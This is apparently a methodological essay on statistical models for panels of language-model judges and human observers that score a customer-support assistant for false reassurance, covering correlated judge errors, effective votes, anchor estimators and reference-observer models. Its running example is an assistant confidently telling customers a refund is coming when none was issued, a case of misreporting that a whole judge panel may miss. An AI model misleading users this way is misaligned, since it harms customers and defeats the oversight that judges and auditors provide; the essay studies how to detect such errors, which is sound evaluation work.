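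The experiment on the instructions supports the first conclusion well, although it covers only one task. The equivalence is less certain. The three coders had no training or trial round and never discussed difficult cases, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. An alpha of 0.28 is also a low standard to match. The support company could still use the method to find weak points in its rubric, by having several models label the transcripts and asking the auditor to read those on which the models disagree.

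### Equal agreement and unequal errors

Two observers can agree equally often with the other annotators but make opposite mistakes. Suppose most annotators find false reassurance in 200 of 1,000 transcripts. One worker misses 50 of these, and a language model flags all 200 plus 50 harmless transcripts. Each agrees with the majority on 950 transcripts, so the alt-test would score them equally, but the estimated rate of false reassurance is 15% from the worker's labels and 25% from the model's. Models and humans have been found to disagree on the same texts, but this does not rule out opposite mistakes, because they may favour different labels on those texts.

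A model can even pass because it is unlike a human rater. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible score on the alt-test goes to a judge that always predicts the annotators' average mark, or their majority vote for categorical marks. In the numerical example, one human's marks have a variance of 1, while the average of three humans has a variance of 0.5 + 0.5/3 = 0.67. A judge that predicted this average would get a perfect score but fail the test of equal error variances. Omar and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since replacing a human with a model raised agreement in 49 of the 71 combinations that passed. They also offer a stricter version, in which a model fails if it raises agreement too much.

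Neither test can detect an error that the language model shares with the human raters. A pass justifies using the language model in place of one more rater from the same pool, on the same question and kind of material, but it does not justify giving the language model and the human raters the same parameters in a latent-variable model.

### Choosing a model for the judges

When deciding how to treat its judges, the company should consider the size of each difference as well as its statistical significance. If it ran six independent tests at the 5% level, it would find at least one significant difference 26% of the time even if the judges did not really differ.

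- **Keep the pool** if the company draws its judges at random and the differences in severity and loading are within its tolerance. It should count a pass on the dispersion test only if it had enough transcripts to detect differences that matter. It can also keep a pool of judges with different severities if it draws new judges for each transcript, but it will need more of them to get the same precision.
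- **Correct severity** if the averages differ but the loadings and covariances do not. The correction applies to one version of each judge, one rubric and one kind of material.
- **Split the pool by family** if judges within a family pass the other tests but resemble each other more than they resemble outsiders. The company should then draw equally from each family and add a family term to the model.
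- **Treat each judge as fixed** if loadings or covariances still differ within families, or if the conclusion is about these particular judges anyway. Each judge then gets its own intercept, loading and error variance.

Unequal error variances do not require a different choice if the model allows for them. A new version of a judge has to go through the tests again.

Most panels of models from different vendors will probably end up with fixed judges, based on the essay audit and Sunkavalli's six language models. But when Sunkavalli fitted a model with free loadings to those six judges, together with external scores whose errors he had constructed, the estimates were unstable and did not recover the known values. The company therefore needs reports from a different kind of observer, such as the auditor, as well as a flexible model of its judges.

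## Errors that a whole pool of judges shares

A panel of judges can pass every test of interchangeability even when all of them are wrong. Suppose an assistant tells a customer, in confident and friendly wording, that a refund is on its way when nobody has issued it. If none of the judges can see the refund database, they may all give the transcript a high score. They would then be interchangeable because they all make the same mistake.

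### Interchangeable judges with a common error

In the model for random draws, two judges' observer factors are independent, but only as deviations from the pool's average, and that average may itself be wrong. With means subtracted and loadings of 1, a judge's mark is

J = t + c + e

Suppose a judge's score for a transcript is t + c + e, where t is the transcript's actual freedom from false reassurance, c is the error that the whole pool makes on that transcript, and e is everything peculiar to the judge. The trait in the pool model is T = t + c. If t has a variance of 1 and c an independent variance of 0.8, the scores of any two judges have a covariance of 1.8. The covariances would be the same if there were no shared error and t had a variance of 1.8. Every score contains t and c only as a sum, so no number of judges or transcripts can separate the two. As judges are added, the reliability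 of their average score approaches 1, but its correlation with t approaches only 1/√1.8, or about 0.75.

Yes-or-no verdicts have the same problem. Suppose a judge approves a correct label with probability 0.8 and a wrong one with probability 0.2. If judges err independently, each approval multiplies the odds that the label is correct by 4, and five approvals multiply them by 1,024. But if a shared preference for long answers raises the approval rate of a wrong label to 0.8 as well, five approvals are no evidence that the label is correct. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) calls this aliasing and proves that a method which assumes independence can assign a wrong label a probability arbitrarily close to 1. It also proves that a new label can resolve the ambiguity under certain conditions. The paper's procedure keeps both explanations open and decides when other evidence is worth collecting,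 but it requires knowing in advance how strongly the bias affects each source.

### Nine judges and two effective votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured shared errors on short texts that 100 people had already labelled. Nine language models from seven families judged 1,000 items from each of three data sets. In MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two explanations. Kohli treated the majority human label as the correct answer and gave each sample equal shares of items with low, medium and high human disagreement.

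Kohli marked each judge's answers as right or wrong and correlated the errors for all 36 pairs of judges. On MNLI the mean correlation was 0.391. The effective number of votes follows from the formula for repeated calls of one judge, with the correlation φ between different judges' errors in place of ρ:

n / (1 + (n − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

For a larger panel with the same correlation, the limit is 1/0.391 = 2.6.

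Kohli also ran the panel on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two answers.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Dawid–Skene method | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Votes weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
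| Predicted majority with independent errors | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

For the last row, Kohli simulated judges that had the same error rates as the real ones at each level of difficulty but voted independently. The real judges' majority vote was 7 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the simulated majority vote. The real majority beat the best single judge only on MNLI, by 0.2 points. That comparison somewhat favours the single judge, because Kohli needed the correct answers to identify the best one.

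More elaborate ways of combining the votes helped little. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement without using labels, did worse than a simple majority on MNLI. Weighting votes by accuracy requires labels and gained at most 0.2 points. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap to the accuracy predicted if the judges' errors were independent. Weights based on the error correlations closed 21% of that gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI.

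Hard items can make even independent judges err together. To test whether this explained the correlation, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar human disagreement. The mean correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060, so difficulty for people explains little of it, though some items may be hard only for language models. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if they erred independently. 36 of these were in the third of the sample on which people disagreed most, so some of the judges' errors may be defensible readings. Even so, unanimous judges were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. A unanimous panel would therefore not prove to the support company that a transcript is harmless.

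Human panels had 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the language models. Kohli estimated this by drawing ten of the 100 human labels for each item, which treats the annotators as exchangeable. With nine labels, the range would be about 3.9 to 5.5. A more serious problem is that the human majority also defines the correct answer, so an error that most people share counts as correct, while an error that all the language models share counts as nine errors. The comparison shows that the models share errors that people in general do not, but it cannot show how many errors people share.

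### Why the two formulas agree

Kohli checked the figure of 2.18 by dividing the number of judges by the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix, which measures the strength of the panel's main common pattern. This formula does not assume equal correlations, and it gave 2.16. Kohli concluded that treating the judges as exchangeable was valid for this panel.

The match is weak evidence that the judges are interchangeable, because the two formulas agree whenever each judge has about the same average correlation with the rest of the panel. For example, if four judges form two pairs, with a correlation of 0.6 within each pair and 0.2 between pairs, the mean correlation is 0.33 and both formulas give exactly 2, although it matters which judge replaces which. In the actual panel, the correlations ranged from 0.161, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout, to 0.603, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude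 Sonnet 4.5. With 1,000 items, a correlation has a sampling error of only about 0.03, so these differences are real. The effective number describes only this panel, and another nine judges could have a different one.

### Newer judges and more varied panels

Most of Kohli's judges are now outdated, but newer ones seem to share more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench. The judges were right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made their three votes equivalent to 1.41 independent ones.

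Wrong benchmark labels could explain part of the correlation between judges' errors. Suppose two judges err independently on 4% of pairs, and 4% of the labels are also wrong. Both judges will usually appear wrong on the mislabelled pairs. Their measured accuracy is then 92% and their measured errors have a correlation of 0.46, although their true errors are uncorrelated. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random and found that the correlation hardly changed. But their ten open-weight judges were wrong on more than a third of pairs, so a few bad labels mattered much less.

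Mixing strong and weak judges gave more independent errors. The errors of frontier and open-weight judges had an average correlation of only 0.07. A panel of six frontier and five open-weight judges had 3.83 effective votes, but its majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges alone. The effective number of votes describes the variance of an average and does not predict accuracy. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations on e-commerce data, had only about 2.6 effective votes, yet its panel outperformed every individual judge. Kohli's result that the best judge does as well as the panel does not always hold.

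The measured correlation can fall as a panel gets worse. Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference labels on pairs where judges with a strong position bias had chosen the answer labelled correct, so that their choice now counted as wrong. Reversing 20% of the labels lowered the correlation from 0.22 to 0.07 and raised the apparent number of effective votes from 3.4 to 6.0. Among the pairs with the strongest majorities, the majority was right on 90% when 5% of labels were reversed and on 79% when 20% were.

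Choosing judges from different families helps less consistently than Anand's data suggested. In *SynthAVE* the error correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, but in Kohli's panel the difference was only 0.047, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also found that mixing families did not restore independence when the judges had the same prompt. Asking Kohli's judges to reason step by step raised their mean correlation to 0.456.

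Shared errors also affect significance tests. If ten judges compare two versions of the assistant on 100 customer messages, their 1,000 votes are not independent. In Hossain and colleagues' resampled sets of 100 pairs, a test that treated every vote as independent was significant 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test with one observation per pair. The second test has the right standard error but does not remove the shared error, so the result will still be wrong if all ten judges prefer the more soothing version.

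### A different kind of automated judge

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tests whether a judge with a different design makes different mistakes. A decision model returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. The paper compares two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language model judges on essays, dialogues and chatbot replies.

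The test compared three language models' answers with each decision model's 12 most confident errors on each of seven data sets with graded scales. The language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%), compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. They repeated the Decider's wrong answer in 86.5% of verdicts, compared with an expected 47.9%. On all seven data sets, the judges agreed more with each other than with the human labels.

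Some of these shared errors may not be misunderstandings. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on material with several human raters, 62 were cases where the raters disagreed. The raters may also have followed conventions that were missing from the judges' rubric. The one clear exception to the pattern was a set of learner essays, where the language models repeated the Decider's confident errors no more often than expected. The Decider is also more like the other language models than its design suggests, since it is a fine-tuned language model and its training code uses an OpenAI model to label some of the data. For the support company, a judge that reads the same transcript with the same rubric may add little, however it works internally.

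In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited scientific claims to make them either broader or more strongly worded. All seven judges noticed the broader scope more often than the stronger wording. This weakness seems especially relevant to false reassurance. If it carries over to customer support, a whole panel might miss the change from "your refund should arrive" to "your refund will arrive", and agreement among the judges would not reveal the error.

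### Models of shared error without outside scores

Some methods try to remove shared errors using only the judges' scores. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models each score as a mixture of quality and confounders, which are other influences that affect several judges, such as length. For numerical scores, it splits the inverse of the judges' covariance matrix into a few common factors and direct links between particular judges, then takes the strongest factor as quality. With 11 to 20 small open-weight judges, CARE had the lowest error of the methods tested on all six data sets with numerical scores, up to 26.8% below that of a majority vote.

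CARE can separate a confounder from quality only if the two affect the judges differently. The proof that it can recover the factors requires the two patterns of effects to be orthogonal, or nearly so. Suppose four judges respond equally to quality, but two reward length and the other two penalise it by the same amount. The effects are then 1, 1, 1, 1 for quality and 1, 1, −1, −1 for length, which are orthogonal. In the model J = t + c + e, both patterns are 1, 1, 1, 1, so CARE would find a single factor with a variance of 1.8 and label it quality. Picking the strongest factor would also select the confounder if it were stronger than quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small human-rated set for such cases.

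Dependence between judges can also be useful. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, describe judges that each say yes half the time whatever the truth, but agree with one another much more when the true answer is yes. No number of such judges helps a method that assumes independence, but a method that uses their agreement becomes almost perfect as judges are added. Modelling the dependence also improved results on three real tasks. Kohli's poor results with aggregation therefore do not rule out every aggregation method. But none of these methods can detect an error that every judge makes in the same way.

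### Anchors that may share the error

Scores from outside the pool can separate t from c if the outside observers share less of the error. Sunkavalli, whose dispersion test checks whether the judges fit this model, uses at least two judges and two anchors. Let anchor 1 be the auditor and anchor 2 the end user:

A₁ = t + (β₁/σ²_c)c + u₁

A₂ = t + (β₂/σ²_c)c + u₂

β₁ and β₂ are the anchors' covariances with c, and u₁ and u₂ are their own independent errors. An anchor with β = 0 is clean, while one with β = σ²_c contains as much of the shared error as a judge does. The auditor may share some of it because confident wording impresses people too, and the user may share more.

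The analyst can calculate four covariances from the marks:

- K = σ²_t + σ²_c, between two judges
- M₁ = σ²_t + β₁, between the judges and the auditor
- M₂ = σ²_t + β₂, between the judges and the user
- P₁₂ = σ²_t + β₁β₂/σ²_c, between the auditor and the user

There are four unknowns. If we subtract σ²_t from K and from P₁₂ and multiply the results, we get β₁β₂. Doing the same with M₁ and M₂ also gives β₁β₂, so

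(K − σ²_t)(P₁₂ − σ²_t) = (M₁ − σ²_t)(M₂ − σ²_t)

The squared terms cancel, which leaves

σ²_t = (K P₁₂ − M₁M₂) / (K + P₁₂ − M₁ − M₂)

Let σ²_t = 1, σ²_c = 0.8, β₁ = 0.2 and β₂ = 0.5. The covariances are K = 1.8, M₁ = 1.2, M₂ = 1.5 and P₁₂ = 1 + 0.1/0.8 = 1.125. The formula gives σ²_t = (2.025 − 1.8) / (2.925 − 2.7) = 0.225/0.225 = 1, matching the value set above. Subtraction then recovers σ²_c = 0.8, β₁ = 0.2 and β₂ = 0.5.

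Analysts often assume that one anchor is free of the shared error, much as a reference-observer model defines the trait by one observer's true score. If the company assumes this of the auditor, it sets β₁ = 0 and takes M₁ as its estimate of σ²_t, which gives 1.2 instead of 1. Its estimate of σ²_c falls to 0.6, and its estimate of β₂ is M₂ − M₁ = 0.3 instead of 0.5. In general, this last estimate equals β₂ − β₁, so if the auditor shared the error as much as the user does, the user would appear free of it.

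Sunkavalli simulated this mistake. Contamination here is the correlation between an anchor's total error and c, and the second anchor's true value was always 0.5.

| True contamination of the trusted anchor | Estimated contamination of the second anchor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.502 |
| 0.2 | 0.411 |
| 0.4 | 0.270 |
| 0.6 | −0.002 |

The estimator that relies on neither anchor stayed at 0.501 throughout. An analyst who wants to rely on the auditor can at least compare M₁ with P₁₂, which are equal if the auditor is clean. In the example they are 1.2 and 1.125, a difference that sampling error could easily hide in a few hundred transcripts.

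### Conditions for using the anchor model

The anchors have to differ from the judges. If an anchor contains the shared error in full, so that β = σ²_c, the formula becomes 0/0. When β is close to σ²_c, the estimate exists but is very imprecise. Another language model from the same pool therefore cannot serve as an anchor.

An error that all judges and both anchors share equally remains undetectable. Suppose the refund database is wrong and misleads all the judges and anchors equally, adding 0.3 to all four covariances. The formula then gives σ²_t = 1.3, which includes the shared error's variance as quality variance, while the estimates of σ²_c, β₁ and β₂ do not change.

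The judges may also share a second error that does not affect the anchors, for instance because they all read the same instructions. Such an error usually makes the anchors look cleaner than they are. Sunkavalli advises against using the estimator on panels with a common prompt, whatever the diagnostic tests show. That would exclude the support company's panel unless the company gave its judges independently written instructions.

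Both real panels that Sunkavalli tested failed the dispersion test, so no real panel has yet qualified for the estimator. Using it despite this failure can give very bad estimates. With the six language model judges and three artificial anchors whose true contaminations were 0, 0.4 and 0.7, the estimates were 0.887, 0.960 and 1.026. The clean anchor looked almost completely contaminated, and 1.026 is impossible for a correlation. After Sunkavalli used the known answers to correct the judges' loadings, the estimates were 0.024, 0.268 and 0.558. Even with this correction, the 95% interval for the middle anchor ran from −0.56 to 0.71, and a company could make the correction only if it already knew the quality it wanted to measure.

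The formula uses covariances, which depend on the distances between marks, but ordinal scores such as "poor", "fair" and "good" only give an order. If all judges and anchors use ordinal scores, contaminations of 0.30 and 0.80 can produce exactly the same data, and adding more ordinal anchors does not help. With ordinal judges and at least three anchors on continuous scales, the contamination can be estimated, though with roughly ten times the variance. Coding the categories as 1, 2 and 3 and treating them as continuous gave erratic results. The company's marks from 0 to 10 are also ordinal, strictly speaking, so before relying on the formula, the company should simulate how much rounding to whole marks affects the estimates.

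## The model for fixed, distinct observers

The auditor, the end user and the probe do not come from a common pool, so there is no pool average to use as the trait. Averaging the three would mix an expert's reading, a customer's experience and a network's activations, and it would be unclear what the result measured. *A Multitrait-Multimethod Model with Minimal Assumptions* (Eid, 2000) instead uses one observer as the reference. That observer's true score is the trait, and the model describes each other observer by how well the trait predicts that observer's true score.

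The model's full name is the correlated traits–correlated (methods minus one) model, or CT-C(M−1). M is the number of observers, and the model has one fewer observer factor than observers. Eid and colleagues recommend it for structurally different observers. Geiser and colleagues compare it to a regression with a categorical predictor such as region, where one region is the baseline and the coefficients describe how the others differ from it. The support company chooses the auditor as its baseline because the auditor reads every transcript and applies the company's written definition of false reassurance.

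### From marks to observer factors

Let A, U and P stand for the auditor, the user and the probe. Each mark is again a true score plus random error. If the user's first mark sets the scale, the user's two marks are

Y_1U = T_U + E_1U

Y_2U = α_2U + λ_2U T_U + E_2U

The auditor and the probe have equations of the same form. The analyst then regresses the user's true score on the auditor's:

T_U = a_U + b_U T_A + M_U

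The first two terms sum to the user's expected true score on a transcript, given the auditor's true score. The residual M_U is the user's observer factor. The probe's equation has the same form, with a_P, b_P and M_P.

Suppose the auditor's true scores have a mean of 6 and the users' true scores have a mean of 8. Both have a standard deviation of 2, and they correlate at 0.6. The slope b_U is then 0.6 and the intercept a_U is 8 − 0.6 × 6 = 4.4. On a transcript where the auditor's true score is 3, the expected user score is 4.4 + 0.6 × 3 = 6.2. If this user's true score is 9, M_U is 9 − 6.2 = +2.8.

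The raw difference between the two observers on this transcript is 6 points. Two of these points come from the users' general leniency, which the intercept accounts for. Another 1.2 arise because the slope is below 1, so the expected user score is closer to the users' average than the auditor's score is to the auditor's average. Only the remaining 2.8 points come from the observer factor.

Geiser and colleagues describe an alternative model that uses the raw difference as the observer factor. It is easier to explain to a manager, but it requires both observers to use the same scale. That requirement suits a probe poorly, because a probe's output has no natural unit. The regression doesn't require a shared scale, since b_P converts one scale into the other.

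### One factor fewer than there are observers

There is no M_A because regressing the auditor's true score on itself leaves no residual. Counting parameters leads to the same result. The three true scores have three variances and three covariances, and the model replaces these six numbers with six others: the variance of T_A, the two slopes, and the variances and covariance of M_U and M_P. This leaves no information for a third observer factor to describe, and models that include one often give unstable results.

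*Data-Generating Mechanisms Versus Constructively-Defined Latent Variables in Multitrait-Multimethod Analysis* (Geiser, Koch and Eid, 2014) describes CT-C(M−1) as a reparameterization of a basic model of true scores. In the form used here, it fits the data exactly as well as a model that lets the three true scores correlate, so a good fit is not evidence that the auditor is right.

An observer factor is uncorrelated with the trait for the same reason that any regression residual is uncorrelated with its predictor. The slope is the covariance of the two true scores divided by the variance of T_A, so

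Cov(M_U, T_A) = Cov(T_U, T_A) − b_U Var(T_A) = 2.4 − 0.6 × 4 = 0

Eid stresses that this follows from the definition and cannot be wrong in an application. The raw difference T_U − T_A lacks this property. In the example it correlates with T_A at −0.45, because the gap between user and auditor tends to be largest where the auditor's score is low.

The zero correlation holds only between a factor and its own trait. If the auditor also marks politeness, the user's factor for false reassurance may well correlate with the auditor's politeness score, since a polite assistant could make users overlook an empty promise.

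Three assumptions in Eid's model can fail:

- The regression of each true score on the reference is a straight line with a positive slope.
- Everything peculiar to one observer can be described by a single factor, which may affect that observer's marks to different degrees.
- The random errors of different marks are uncorrelated.

The straight-line assumption is doubtful for users. If they give a 9 or 10 to everything except blatant falsehoods, their scores will be flat over most of the auditor's range and drop steeply at the bottom. A straight-line model would count this bend as part of M_U. Plotting the users' average score against the auditor's score is a quick way to check for it.

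### Consistency and specificity

Because M_U and T_A are uncorrelated, the variance of the user's true score splits into two parts:

Var(T_U) = b_U² Var(T_A) + Var(M_U)

Consistency is the share of an observer's true-score variance that the reference predicts, and specificity is the share it does not predict, so the two sum to 1. With a single true score per observer, consistency is the squared correlation between the observer's true score and the reference's.

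Suppose the company's three observers have these true-score correlations:

| | Auditor | User | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| User | 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Probe | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 |

With the auditor as reference, the user has a consistency of 0.6² = 0.36 and a specificity of 0.64. The probe has a consistency of 0.4² = 0.16 and a specificity of 0.84. The user's true score typically lies 2 × √0.64 = 1.6 points from the value predicted from the auditor's true score. The auditor has neither coefficient, because the auditor's true score is the trait. With the user or the probe as reference, all these figures would have to be recalculated.

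These coefficients, like correlations, do not reflect an observer's severity, so an observer can have a consistency near 1 and still pass most of the transcripts that the auditor fails.

Researchers report these coefficients in two versions. Papa, Litson and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Statistical Mediation with Multiple Informants*, report shares of the true-score variance, as above, whereas Geiser and colleagues report shares of the total variance of the marks, including random error. If the user's marks have a reliability of 0.75, the second version gives a consistency of 0.27, a specificity of 0.48 and an error share of 0.25.

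The difference can be large. In *Uncovering Hidden Framings in Dark Triad Self-Ratings*, people rated themselves on the same statements in general and in particular settings such as work. On one statement about Machiavellianism, the general and work ratings correlated at 0.64, so they shared 41% of their variance, while the consistency of the true scores was 0.75.

### Observers who depart from the auditor together

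In the model for random draws, observer factors are uncorrelated because the draws are independent. Nobody draws the user and the probe, so M_U and M_P are free to correlate. With all true scores rescaled to a variance of 1, their covariance is the correlation between user and probe minus the part that runs through the auditor:

0.3 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.06

Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

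0.06 / √(0.64 × 0.84) = 0.08

This is the partial correlation of the user's and the probe's true scores, holding the auditor's constant. If the user and the probe were related only through the auditor, they would correlate at 0.24, slightly below the actual 0.3. When the user scores a transcript higher than the auditor's score predicts, the probe is therefore hardly more likely than usual to do the same. If the user and the probe had correlated at only 0.1, the factors would correlate at −0.19, and the two would tend to deviate from the auditor-based predictions in opposite directions.

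### How much data the model needs

As before, each observer must give at least two marks. Two marks from each of three observers yield 21 variances and covariances. The model has 15 parameters: the six listed above, three free loadings and six error variances. This leaves six degrees of freedom for testing its fit.

Two marks are enough only if the observers are related. The loading of the probe's second mark is that mark's covariance with an auditor mark, divided by the first mark's covariance with the same auditor mark. If the probe were unrelated to the other observers, both covariances would be zero and the loading could be anything. The company can avoid the problem by setting the probe's two loadings equal, which is reasonable because each mark is an average of the same output over half of the messages.

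Papa and colleagues use a version that needs more marks per observer, because it gives every mark one loading on the trait and a separate one on the observer factor. With two marks per observer, the loadings on M_U and M_P could be estimated only through the correlation of 0.08 between the factors, which is far too weak. Papa and colleagues created three scores per informant and trait so that each factor could be estimated even if it was unrelated to the others.

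With several marks per trait, the model can also include a separate factor for each trait for the same observer. With a single mark per trait, the analyst has to assume that a user who is more positive than the auditor about false reassurance is correspondingly more positive about politeness. In Papa and colleagues' data on children's behaviour, one informant's factors for different traits correlated at only 0.46 to 0.58 in absolute value, so this kind of assumption would have been wrong.

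Even small differences in what one observer's scores measure can matter. Geiser and colleagues had three hyperactivity scores from each mother, father and teacher. A model with one true score per rater fitted badly, with a chi-square of 270 on 24 degrees of freedom. They added factors for what the second and third scores measured that the first did not, and the chi-square fell to 18 on 17 degrees of freedom. These factors affected the parents' scores but hardly the teachers'. The company may need such a factor for its second question, which the auditor and the user answer but the probe does not cover.

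In simulations by Geiser and colleagues with three observers, three marks each and 250 or 1,000 targets, the correctly specified model failed to converge in only 0.8% of 162,000 runs. But a model that converges may still give imprecise estimates. Even if the marks contained no random error, the 95% interval for the user's consistency of 0.36 would run from about 0.26 to 0.45 with 250 transcripts, and from 0.31 to 0.41 with 1,000. For the factor correlation of 0.08, the intervals would be −0.04 to 0.21 and 0.02 to 0.14. Real marks contain error, so the company would need most of its 1,000 transcripts to distinguish that correlation from zero.

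### Mothers, fathers and teachers

Geiser and colleagues applied the model to ratings of 709 Spanish children of about eight, with the mothers as reference. The results for hyperactivity were:

| | Fathers | Teachers |
|---|---|---|
| True-score correlation with mothers | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Square of that correlation | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Consistency, as a share of the scores' variance | 0.53–0.60 | 0.15–0.16 |
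| Specificity, as a share of the scores' variance | 0.27–0.31 | 0.73–0.77 |

The ranges cover each rater's three scores. Mothers' ratings account for about two thirds of the reliable variance in fathers' ratings and less than a fifth of that in teachers' ratings. Random error made up only 6 to 12% of the variance in teachers' scores, so their high specificity is not a sign of careless rating.

Fathers' and teachers' true scores also correlated at 0.42. We would expect 0.81 × 0.42 = 0.34 from the mothers' ratings alone, and the formula for the factor correlation gives 0.15, the value Geiser and colleagues report. Fathers' and teachers' ratings therefore have little in common beyond what they share with mothers' ratings.

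The teachers' average was clearly lower than the parents' (0.71 against 1.10), but none of these coefficients reflects that difference. For inattention, Geiser and colleagues could not compare the averages directly because the teachers' intercepts differed from the parents', but they could still interpret consistency and specificity.

Factor correlations can be much higher. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validities of SCBE-30 Questionnaire*, Fernandes, Santos and colleagues (2020) had mothers, fathers and teachers rate 369 Portuguese preschool children on social competence, aggression and anxious withdrawal. With teachers as reference, the mothers' and fathers' factors for the same trait correlated at 0.71 to 0.82. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that parents share a view of the child that teachers do not, and write that when mothers over- or underestimate a child's behaviour compared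 with teachers, fathers do the same. This wording suggests that the teachers are right, but the correlation would be equally high if both parents knew how the child behaves at home.

### Distortion and valid information

The same problem affects every observer factor. Specificity covers everything an observer reliably reports that the reference does not predict, whether it is a distortion or something only this observer knows. Some users may score a transcript higher than the auditor would because the assistant's friendly tone swayed them, and others because they know from an earlier call that the refund is real.

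Suppose M_U is the sum of two independent parts, valid information and distortion. The user's specificity is 0.64 whether valid information has variance 0.60 and distortion 0.04, or the reverse. The covariances among the marks can be identical in both cases, so neither more transcripts nor more marks per user would distinguish them.

Part of an observer factor may come from the reference observer's mistakes. Suppose the truth has a variance of 1, and the auditor's true score is the truth plus a lasting error with a variance of 0.25. A user who always sees the truth then correlates at 1/√1.25 = 0.89 with the auditor, which gives a consistency of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.2. The specificity comes entirely from the auditor's error. If the probe also tracked the truth perfectly, the two observer factors would correlate at 1, and an analyst who trusted the auditor would interpret this as a strong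 shared bias.

Papa and colleagues' study shows how much can depend on the interpretation. In 454 families, mothers, fathers and children reported on the children's behaviour, with the mothers' reports as the reference. The children's average age was 12.7 years.

| Trait | Father's consistency | Child's consistency | Reliability of child's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsivity | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
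| Frustration tolerance | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Externalizing problems, such as aggression | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.79 |

Children's reports of their externalizing problems were about as reliable as their mothers', yet the mothers' reports predicted only 2% of the true-score variance in the children's reports. The children may have hidden or exaggerated their behaviour, or their mothers may not have known what they did outside the home. Papa and colleagues call the deviations from the mothers' reports both "informant biases" and "unique perspectives", and their data fit either description.

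*Conceptual, methodological, and measurement factors that disqualify use of measurement invariance techniques* (De Los Reyes, Tyrell and colleagues, 2022) reviews two competing explanations for such discrepancies in research on children's mental health. One is that a parent in a low mood notices and remembers more bad behaviour, which distorts the parent's report. The other is that children behave differently at home and at school, and each adult reports what happens in one place.

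De Los Reyes and colleagues think most discrepancies have mixed causes but that the evidence favours the second explanation. In one study they cite, trained raters observed young children's behaviour. When only the parent or only the teacher had reported disruptive behaviour, the child tended to be disruptive in one setting and not in the other. This is good evidence because the raters' observations did not depend on either adult's report. It shows that some discrepancies contain valid information, but not how much of a given observer factor is valid information.

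De Los Reyes and colleagues also want researchers to stop testing measurement invariance across such informants, because they think the tests treat valid differences as faults. This objection applies less to CT-C(M−1), because the model does not need equal intercepts or loadings to calculate consistency and specificity, and it keeps the disagreement as a factor that the analyst can study. But the objection does apply if the analyst calls that factor "bias" without outside evidence.

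Outside evidence may support different observers for different purposes. Sideridis and Alghamdi (2026), in *Whose School Is Safe?*, compared reports on school safety from children, teachers and principals in 12,955 schools. The typical correlation between reports from two kinds of informant was below 0.10. The children's reports accounted for 95% of the variance that the three reports together explained in students' sense of belonging, but only 44% of the variance they together explained in mathematics achievement.

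The three reports together explained only 1 to 13% of the differences between schools, so these shares are less impressive than they look. The informants also answered different questions, since children said whether they felt safe and principals said how serious a problem fights were. Students reported belonging too, although Sideridis and Alghamdi made sure that no student supplied both the safety report and the outcome. Even so, the study gives reason not to call one observer valid in general.

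The support company could check its user factor against records that none of the three observers produced, such as the refund database, but it would have to choose which record to use. Users know whether the refund eventually arrived, so their factor may predict that well. A record of whether anyone had issued the refund when the assistant promised it is closer to the definition of false reassurance, but users may not have that information. If the factor correlated with the chosen record at 0.3, the record would account for 9% of the factor's variance, and the other 91% could still be either distortion or valid information of another kind.

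## How the choice of reference observer changes what counts as bias

The company made the auditor its reference, so the users' observer factor M_U measures how far users' scores depart from what the auditor's scores predict. A high M_U for some transcripts does not by itself show that users are biased there, though a manager who hears of it will probably conclude that they are. Bias is a departure from some standard, and analysts of reports from several observers use at least four standards, which can give opposite answers for the same transcript.

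### Four definitions

In the table, T_A, T_U and T_P are the true scores of the auditor, the user and the probe on one transcript. T_J is the true score of a judge drawn from a pool.

| Standard | Bias on one transcript | Requirement for the scales | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction from a reference observer | T_U − (a_U + b_U T_A) | No common scale, only a straight-line relation | Did the user score the transcript higher than users usually do when the auditor gives it this score? |
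| Score of a reference observer | T_U − T_A | Same zero point and unit for user and auditor | Did the user score it higher than the auditor did? |
| Average of all observers used | T_U − (T_A + T_U + T_P)/3 | Same zero point and unit for everyone | Did the user score it higher than the observers did on average? |
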